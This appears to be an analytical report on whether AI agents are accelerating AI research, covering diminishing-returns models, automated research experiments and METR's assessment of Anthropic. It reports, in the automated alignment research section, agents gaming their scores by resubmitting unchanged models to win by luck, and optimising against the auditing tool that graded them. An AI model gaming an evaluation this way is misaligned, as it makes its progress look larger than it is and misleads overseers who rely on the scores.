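Cunningham and Shetty give two very rough estimates of how much professional work agents could replace on a well-studied problem in March 2026: about a week and around a month. METR's later horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 is only about 22 hours of labour at $150 an hour, although that agent started from code people had been improving for almost two years.

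Progress can flatten within one generation of AI models and still accelerate from one generation to the next. In a second version of Cunningham and Shetty's model, the improvements that agents find extend the next generation's reach. Suppose a new AI model brings ten more improvements within reach. If those ten let its successor reach twelve more, and the pattern continues, each generation adds more than the last and progress sustains itself. If they let it reach only eight more, later additions shrink to 6.4, then 5.1, and the total, including the first ten, never exceeds 50. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate that number.

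The model also implies that experiments with partly capable agents could be a poor guide to fully capable ones. Agents that can find 90% or even 99% of improvements stall at that level, while agents that can find all of them never hit a ceiling of this kind. A laboratory could therefore find a plateau in every annual test of its agents and still get no warning of the year when the plateau disappears. METR makes a related point about its own measure, which is undefined once agents are better value than people at every budget.

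This model plateaus because it assumes that agents can find some improvements and can never find the others. Real agents might find the harder ones slowly. The model also leaves out, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, that one discovery can make others easier. For example, a new design by a person often creates new settings for agents to tune.

### Systems that search for algorithms or rewrite their own code

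Agents have made larger gains on some other problems. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs, scores every candidate automatically and builds on the best ones. As Cunningham and Shetty recount, Google reported that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute through better scheduling. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on Google's internal systems to check these figures.

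AlphaEvolve thus helped train the models that power it, a small example of the feedback forecasters have in mind. The effect on total training time depends on how much of it that code takes up. For example, if the code accounted for 5% of a training run, making it 23% faster would shorten the run by about 1%. The total speedup also doesn't show how quickly the gains arrived or whether they were slowing by the end.

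In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training code of a small language model. He fixed the goal, the hardware (one H100 chip) and the length of each test (about five minutes). Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. About one change in 35 worked, and each successful change reduced the time by about half a percent on average. Karpathy confirmed that the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, though he did not consider the work novel research. Some of the accepted edits only changed the random seed, the number that sets the model's random starting point, and a gain from that is more likely to be luck than a better method.

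The 11% gain in two days is hard to compare with METR's 1.5% gain in five days because the starting points differed. Dozens of people had already competed to speed up METR's starting code. The apple-picking model predicts that agents will gain less from such code, because people have found many of the easy improvements.

A few systems also rewrite themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two in a survey of automated research. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps versions according to their scores on two programming benchmarks. AIDE2, released in 2026 by the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions that an automated experimenter uses. An outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that score better. According to Kirgis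 and colleagues, AIDE2 beat expert human performance at this task, but that result comes from Weco itself.

People chose the benchmarks for both systems and fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process in advance. Both systems rewrite the software around a language model without changing the model itself, so they can get more out of its abilities but can't train a more capable one. Their progress would be hard to interpret even over many rounds, since scores can level off merely because the benchmark has run out of difficult problems.

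After some disappointing pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to study the logs and improve the software that guided their research agents. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and replaced one rule of thumb with another, but none of this seemed to fix the underlying problems.

### Research questions without a score

The agents in these experiments had an automatic score that showed whether each change had helped. Much research has no such score, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work using the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. Each paper shared some authors with the study. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model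 for tables and spreadsheets no longer resemble its training data.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for chips, and full access to a computer and the internet. The original authors then graded its paper as conference reviewers. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The median forecast from twelve collaborators had been a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept".

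The agents handled the engineering much better than most of these collaborators expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

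Neither agent used half of its budget for model use. Each had an AI reviewer that kept rejecting its drafts, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The researchers extended the five-day deadline by a day because both agents had stopped with papers that their reviewer still rated below the required standard. This suggests that the return on further spending had fallen close to zero while more than half the budget remained, at least for agents left to decide how to spend it.

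To check whether the software connecting the model to its tools was to blame, the team repeated the experiment on tabular data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

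The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which could bias them against a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Each run was graded only once, at the end, so returns can't be calculated from the study. The study does show that these agents could not turn ample resources into good research on two real questions, and most of the faults that reviewers named were errors of judgement that more chips would not have fixed.

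AI may be able to improve itself without doing open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion post, leaves open whether self-improvement requires this ability. Laboratories might get most of their progress from problems whose solutions can be scored.

### Automated alignment research

An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had much better results with the same model on problems of that kind. The researchers asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on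 one chip, and a separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the problem. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Scores kept rising over many attempts on all ten problems, although the agents mostly refined known techniques. On the flattery problem, 98% of their proposals used variants of one published method.

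For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven problems people worked on, and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison.

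Anthropic's headline figures for deception make the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents and people differed less in cost than in score. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 plus the cost of the chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. At similar budgets, agents that could experiment outscored people who could not. Finding the expenditure horizon would require measuring how people's scores change with spending when they can keep testing and revising their methods.

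Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, however, the agents failed at choosing and changing direction. The results probably differ because an agent loses little time on a wrong turn when it gets a reliable score within the hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of work, because testing each fix would take much longer.

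In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is some evidence that a model can help improve a stronger successor. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the final score came from the same auditing tool that Sonnet 5 had been optimising against. Anthropic says the winning method was about 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure, but outsiders cannot check this figure, and it compares work on ten chosen failures with a much broader process.

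These gains don't make a model better at research. A model that deceives people less is safer, but that doesn't make it better at designing its successor. Even if the gains never slowed, they would not produce self-sustaining acceleration.

Some agents also resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. Relying on chance in this way wastes an agent's budget and makes its progress look faster than it is, as METR found with GPT-5.

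### Many agents at once

A laboratory can also run more agents in parallel instead of running one for longer. Forethought expects the resulting huge workforce to make progress much faster, and Chan and colleagues assume in their calculation that doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6.

Naam expects far less from large teams and distinguishes several degrees of diminishing returns. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many with 0.2 and 1,024 times as many with 0.1. If output grows with the logarithm, each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that the difficulty of the problems they can solve grows logarithmically with team size, or more slowly.

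More agents help with speed. A hundred agents working on a hundred separate problems can finish in about the time one agent needs for one problem, so returns hardly diminish. Whether more agents help with a harder problem depends on how likely each one is to solve it alone. If each has an independent 1% chance, a hundred agents have about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the problem is beyond the model's ability, even a million copies will fail. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are rarely independent and the true gain is smaller.

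Speed and difficulty are less distinct than they must be for Naam's argument to hold. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. In practice, a problem that would take one agent a century is out of reach unless the work is spread over many agents. But nobody has reported how far 100 or 1,000 agents would have got, so the announcement doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered.

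Naam's charts compare teams of up to 100 agents with the assumptions in forecasts, then extend the trend to a billion agents, a ten-million-fold extrapolation. The table shows three invented curves that all give the same result at 100 agents.

| Shape of the curve | Gain with 10 agents | With 100 | With a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1.26× | 1.58× | 7.9× |
| Logarithmic | 1.29× | 1.58× | 3.6× |
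| Approaches a ceiling | 1.35× | 1.58× | 2.0× |

These curves would be hard to distinguish in noisy experiments with up to 100 agents. Experiments with small teams can also miss a gain completely. If each agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 100 agents have a 0.01% chance and the curve looks flat, but a million agents have about a 63% chance. Someone would still have to recognise the right answer among a million attempts, which is easier for a formal proof than for a new training method. Naam says that the experiments are imperfect and that he would like more data. The experiments are good evidence that adding agents to a small team has disappointing effects on hard problems, but they don't support a numerical forecast for millions of agents or the forecasts he criticises.

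His theoretical point is sound if research effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from about one million agents to two million would then raise effort by only about 5%, since a million is about 20 doublings from one. With β = 0.5, doubling A cuts the pace by 29%, so progress would slow almost as fast as it does with a fixed workforce. But his data on difficult problems don't measure research effort as a whole.

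Better organisation could also change the curve. When Chen and colleagues stopped their five agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on flattery, down from 23.3%, though each condition was run only once. Anthropic has separately found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. Epoch AI argues that forecasts need to include the rate of improvement in the ability to use a lot of research effort at once. Measuring that rate would mean giving the same open research problem to teams of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 agents built on the same model, and repeating the test whenever the model or the way the agents work together improves.

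## Is AI already speeding up progress inside the laboratories?

Researchers at AI companies use AI systems all day and correct their mistakes, so progress there could speed up long before agents can do good research alone. The most detailed evidence on whether this has happened comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff used Anthropic's internal data to study whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was about to end it.

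### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for. According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes the report at length, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, although these excluded particularly sensitive topics.

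The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years, according to the report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

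METR's overall judgement is similar but less certain. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The most obvious rival explanation is that Anthropic trained bigger models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused Claude Mythos's abilities to jump well beyond those of earlier models, and that Anthropic might not be able to sustain such increases. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still contributed to progress, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change.

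METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, so AI's share seems to have grown since then.

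No experiment supports the 80% guess. METR says its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they might also be consistent with a smaller effect combined with better data or a few good ideas. The strongest reason to take the guess seriously is that METR's team changed its mind after seeing the internal records. Zvi notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

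Diminishing returns were one reason for those low expectations. According to METR, a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gets harder and depends on growing compute, so some other input would probably have to grow very fast. AI labour is the obvious candidate. The acceleration could therefore have happened even if ideas are still getting harder to find, because AI may have added enough research effort to more than offset the growing difficulty, at least for a year.

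METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

### Unreleased models and a slow baseline

The estimate depends a good deal on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the safety and performance document that a company publishes with a model). Adding the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9.

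Zvi thinks the internal models rule out the argument that Mythos brought a single jump and left the pace otherwise unchanged. He says someone could argue this from the released models alone, though he never found it persuasive. The internal models do make a single jump less likely, since several models in a row now lie above the old trend. But three models finished within a few months are weak evidence of a new rate of growth, especially if they share training methods or data.

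The estimate also depends on the baseline period of 2023 to 2025, when METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% higher than the measured one, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. On the public version of the index, progress in the leading models across all companies had already sped up around April 2024 and has been fairly steady since, so some of Anthropic's acceleration could be Anthropic catching up with a trend that other companies had set.

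The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which may also exaggerate the gains. In a separate study, summarised in its *Notes*, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in a well-known programming benchmark. A constant exaggeration would not affect the ratio, because it would inflate progress before and after October 2025 equally. This bias makes the ratio too high only if companies have recently trained more heavily for checkable tasks than they used to.

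Other errors run in the opposite direction. METR lists signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and says the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### A verdict without most of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it was allowed to say so and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. As a result, METR says, the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers who saw all of it still disagreed.

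Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. That criticism is fair, especially of the claims about causes and bottlenecks. The 1.9 estimate comes with a method and a confidence interval, but outsiders have very little they could use to dispute the 80% figure or the claim that there are no bottlenecks. Zvi suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

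Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that revealing them would help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding totals, such as how much research compute goes to AI agents, because a competitor would learn little from them about how to copy the gains.

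METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of fast progress. But METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was that it thought the company had publicly claimed too little acceleration.

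### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

That disagreement concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. One threshold in the policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the definition as making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration if it continues.

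In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

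In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking it had not.

In September Anthropic again said that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration. That statement and METR's November estimate of a factor of 1.9 could describe the same trend, because 1.9 is below 2 and the estimate's confidence interval extends down to 1.5. Anthropic's own estimates were also rising as new models arrived. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. A company that waits for the faster pace to be sustained will also recognise a doubling later than one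 that reports the latest slope.

The two organisations also use different baselines. METR compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy compares it with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with its fastest extended progress without that help. An unusually slow earlier period would therefore inflate METR's ratio more than Anthropic's.

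On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows a decision based on expectations.

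That rule makes sense because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind a model is finished, so a company that waits for them will always learn of an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the same filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it happened. But the determination is based on forecasts rather than measurements, and as Zinner points out, Anthropic doesn't name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them. The filing is therefore weak evidence that progress has already doubled.

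McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. The company still described such a report as planned in the Mythos 5.2 system card, and it had not separately announced its decision when Zinner wrote on 12 November.

### More code and larger claims of uplift

Other evidence comes from what AI does inside the laboratories. It ranges from lines of code, a very indirect measure of research output, to discoveries, a direct one.

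Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This share doesn't measure how much more the company gets done. Anthropic also reports that each contributor now merges eight times as much code a day as before AI. If both figures apply to the same work, each contributor writes up to 1.6 times as much code as before, and AI writes the rest.

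METR's Thomas Kwa tried to convert the eightfold figure into uplift, meaning how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. In the calculation, which METR (2026) published in July, he assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that code and other work contribute equally to their output. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other standard assumptions about how easily code substitutes for other work give 2.75 to 2.91. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the range is 2.33 to 2.66.

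These figures all assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold and the uplift is 2. Engineers may also build things they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth the effort, such as an extra chart or a single-use tool.

Employees' own estimates are higher. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity gains are not the same as faster progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small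 sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR has unusually direct evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterwards they believed that AI had cut it by 20%.

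The trial is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, while newly recruited ones took about 4% less. But many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably held back the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain is likely to be larger.

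In the first trial, people believed they had saved 20% of their time when they had lost 19%, so the uplift of 12 reported in the polls could be far from the truth. The error could be proportionally smaller at higher values, however. The rise from about 6 to 12 within a few months is also harder to dismiss than either figure alone, because people who exaggerate by the same factor each time would still report the trend correctly. Excitement about a new model could explain part of the rise.

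METR has also looked for measures that don't depend on opinion. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to put an upper limit on the productivity gain, according to METR's *Notes*. Transcripts can only give an upper limit because people choose to hand over tasks that AI does well, along with some they would otherwise have skipped.

### Who chooses the work?

Writing code faster helps research less if people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. Anthropic says its employees take on more of these decisions with experience. They first carry out tasks that others have specified, then choose how to reach a goal they are given, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude still has large gaps in its judgement when choosing goals, in both engineering and research. It identifies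 this as what separates current AI from a system that could design its own successor.

Anthropic's automation index sorts the company's research and development work by how much of it Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Naam adds that AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none of them fully autonomously.

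Benjamin Todd, in a comment quoted by Zvi, extrapolates the index and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and to be plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Six months is a short basis for such a forecast, though the rise since February is striking. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and if their ratings of their own contribution became more generous, the index would rise without any change in the research.

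The index measures who does the work, and a laboratory can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without making faster progress. Those tasks might be the least important ones, or ones that AI does more cheaply but no better. By itself, the index is therefore weaker evidence about acceleration than METR's estimate. Its most relevant number here may be the zero for fully autonomous work, since self-directed research consists of such work.

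OpenAI's records of internal research tasks are closer to a direct test because they count whether a model finished real work, not how much of it the model contributed. In these records, OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Naam calculates from the public index that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach 80% on tasks of about 4 hours, about 16 times as long, and GPT-6 Astra on tasks of about 11 hours, about 44 times as long.

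The size of the gap is informative even though the tasks differ, because forecasts often treat benchmark horizons as if they described research. The gap doesn't contradict METR's finding of faster progress, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The timing also differs. OpenAI's data end in July, and the three newest models in METR's estimate finished training between July and October.

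Discoveries would be the closest measure of research output. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate, according to METR's *Notes*. A dated discovery is harder to inflate than a line of code or an answer in a poll. But a field can suddenly produce many discoveries because AI makes it easier to search for minor ones, and public records miss the most valuable improvements in training methods because laboratories keep them secret.

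### How much extra effort would double the pace?

Judging the returns to research requires comparing the faster progress with the growth in research effort that produced it. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. Suppose the same split held at Anthropic before October 2025, and training compute kept growing at the same rate afterward. Algorithmic progress must then have become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast. In the Jones model with λ = 0.6, a 2.8-fold speedup in algorithmic progress takes about 5.6 times as much research effort as the old trend would have supplied.

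How much extra labour this implies depends on the weight of labour relative to experimental compute in research. The table assumes that experimental compute stayed on its trend. The last column shows how fast overall progress would be if researchers really were 12 times as productive.

| Weight of labour | Extra labour needed for 1.9× progress | Overall pace if researchers get 12× as much done |
|---|---|---|
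| 1/3 | 170× | 1.3× |
| 1/2 | 31× | 1.6× |
| 2/3 | 13× | 1.9× |
| 1 | 5.6× | 2.7× |

If labour has a weight of one third, based on OpenAI's spending, even the staff's figure of 12 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3, the bottom of METR's plausible range. Reaching 1.9 would require an additional explanation. Labour may matter more than spending suggests, AI may also make experiments cheaper, or Anthropic may have found unusually good ideas for reasons unrelated to AI. Faster growth in experimental compute could also have contributed, since METR excludes only growth in training compute.

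The table does not account for faster progress soon making further progress harder, and it leaves out the AI assistance researchers already had in the earlier period. Both simplifications matter, but neither changes the general conclusion. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic probably needed several times more research effort to make progress about twice as fast, which is consistent with strongly diminishing returns.

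The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months, which gives an idea of how fast AI labour can grow. If Anthropic's AI labour had also grown 100-fold, a 1.9-fold increase in pace would mean that each 1% of extra AI labour increased speed by about 0.14%. That would be a poor return, but the calculation mixes two companies. It also probably understates the value of further AI labour, because a 100-fold increase from a tiny base may add only a modest amount to the work of the existing staff.

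The growth in the OpenAI figure also can't continue for long, because a share of compute can't exceed 100%. Another 100-fold rise is possible only if coding models still use no more than 1% of the company's research compute.

### A one-off gain or the start of something longer

METR's estimate covers about a year, which is too short to distinguish a temporary speed-up from a self-reinforcing one. Suppose AI had raised research effort 5.6-fold all at once and then stopped improving as a research aid, while all other effort kept tripling every year. With λ and β both at 0.6, the overall pace of progress would start at 1.9 times the old pace, then fall to about 1.25 times after a year and 1.1 times after two. Progress would stay permanently ahead of the old trend, but its pace would be almost back to what it was before.

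In that case Anthropic's acceleration should already be fading, but its estimates have risen with each set of new models, which suggests that AI's contribution kept growing through the year. This is some evidence against a one-time speedup, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration sustains itself. AI's contribution can grow because better models do more with the same chips, or because the company gives them more chips. Only the first means that better AI is itself speeding up the research that improves AI. If the growth comes from more chips, progress would slow once a laboratory could no longer increase its supply faster than before.

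Taken at face value, the staff polls would suggest too strong a feedback loop, because they measure personal productivity rather than the laboratory's research effort. Staff reported a doubling of their own productivity in a few months. With labour weighted at one third, a true doubling of productivity would raise research effort by only 26%. Self-sustaining acceleration would need effort to rise by about 17% for each point on the public index (15% as a logarithmic rate), or to double in fewer than about 4.5 points.

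A better test would compare Anthropic's rate of progress with its spending on AI agents, month by month, to see whether each unit of agent compute now contributes more than it did a year ago. METR had access to records of that spending. If Anthropic published even a rough version of them, outsiders could check whether progress keeps accelerating when the agents' share of its chips isn't growing.

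## Would faster AI research produce general intelligence?

Anthropic's models may be improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, according to an estimate by METR. An AI system could keep getting better at improving algorithms, and at other work with clear goals, without improving equally at everything else people do. Forecasts that automated AI research will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore need an extra step, from research ability to general ability.

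How big a step it is from faster AI research to general intelligence depends on what counts as general intelligence. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the one it is worst at. A standard based on average performance is much easier to meet. If an AI system were 100 times as productive as a professional in three of ten kinds of work and half as productive in the other seven, it would be about 30 times as productive on average but would fail Good's test in seven areas. If a system counts as generally intelligent once it can do an AI researcher's job, no further step is needed.

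In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed another definition of intelligence, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) suggests this definition as one way to quantify intelligence. A system that mastered thousands of tasks through enormous amounts of training might score poorly. But one better learning method could raise its score a great deal, and AI researchers spend much of their time looking for such methods.

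*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI will progress in a line from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Self-improvement could produce a savant system that excels at AI research.

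### Only narrow capabilities have to improve

Cunningham and colleagues model two kinds of AI capability: narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which determine how much AI adds to economic output. Better algorithms may raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. A system that is excellent at redesigning training runs but very bad at managing a hospital can therefore sustain this feedback loop as well as a system that is good at both.

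The sharp distinction between narrow and general capabilities is a simplification, as they acknowledge. Narrow capabilities would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and progress in those fields would affect the economy even without general intelligence.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is the same as before, with narrow capability in place of capability as a whole:

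λ × effort response × narrow capability response > β

Broad capabilities accelerate only if

λ × effort response × narrow capability response + s > β

The broad response is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1%. The parameter s is the percentage by which the broad response changes for each 1% rise in A. If the broad response is constant, s is zero and broad capabilities accelerate along with the algorithms. If the broad response weakens as algorithms improve, s is negative.

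Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and research effort grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then raises its growth rate by about 7%. If each doubling also weakens the broad response by 10%, then after ten doublings algorithms are improving twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing about 30% more slowly. Both would accelerate only if the broad response weakened by less than about 7% per doubling.

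One reason it might weaken is a shortage of data. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary scaling could take AI past human ability at improving algorithms, while other practical work lacks the data for similar gains. Nobody has measured s for broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that capability as a whole responds steadily to better algorithms, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is weak evidence about broad capabilities, since benchmarks favour questions whose answers are easy to mark.

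### How a growth spurt ends

Progress in algorithms can also stall if AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training involves two necessary processes, with compute costs that add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. In the table, each process requires 50 units at first, and AI can improve only the second.

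| Efficiency of the second process | Its cost | Total cost | Its share of the total | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50 | 100 | 50% | 1× |
| 2× | 25 | 75 | 33% | 1.33× |
| 4× | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% | 1.6× |
| 8× | 6.25 | 56.25 | 11% | 1.78× |
| 16× | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% | 1.88× |
| 1,000× | 0.05 | 50.05 | 0.1% | 2× |

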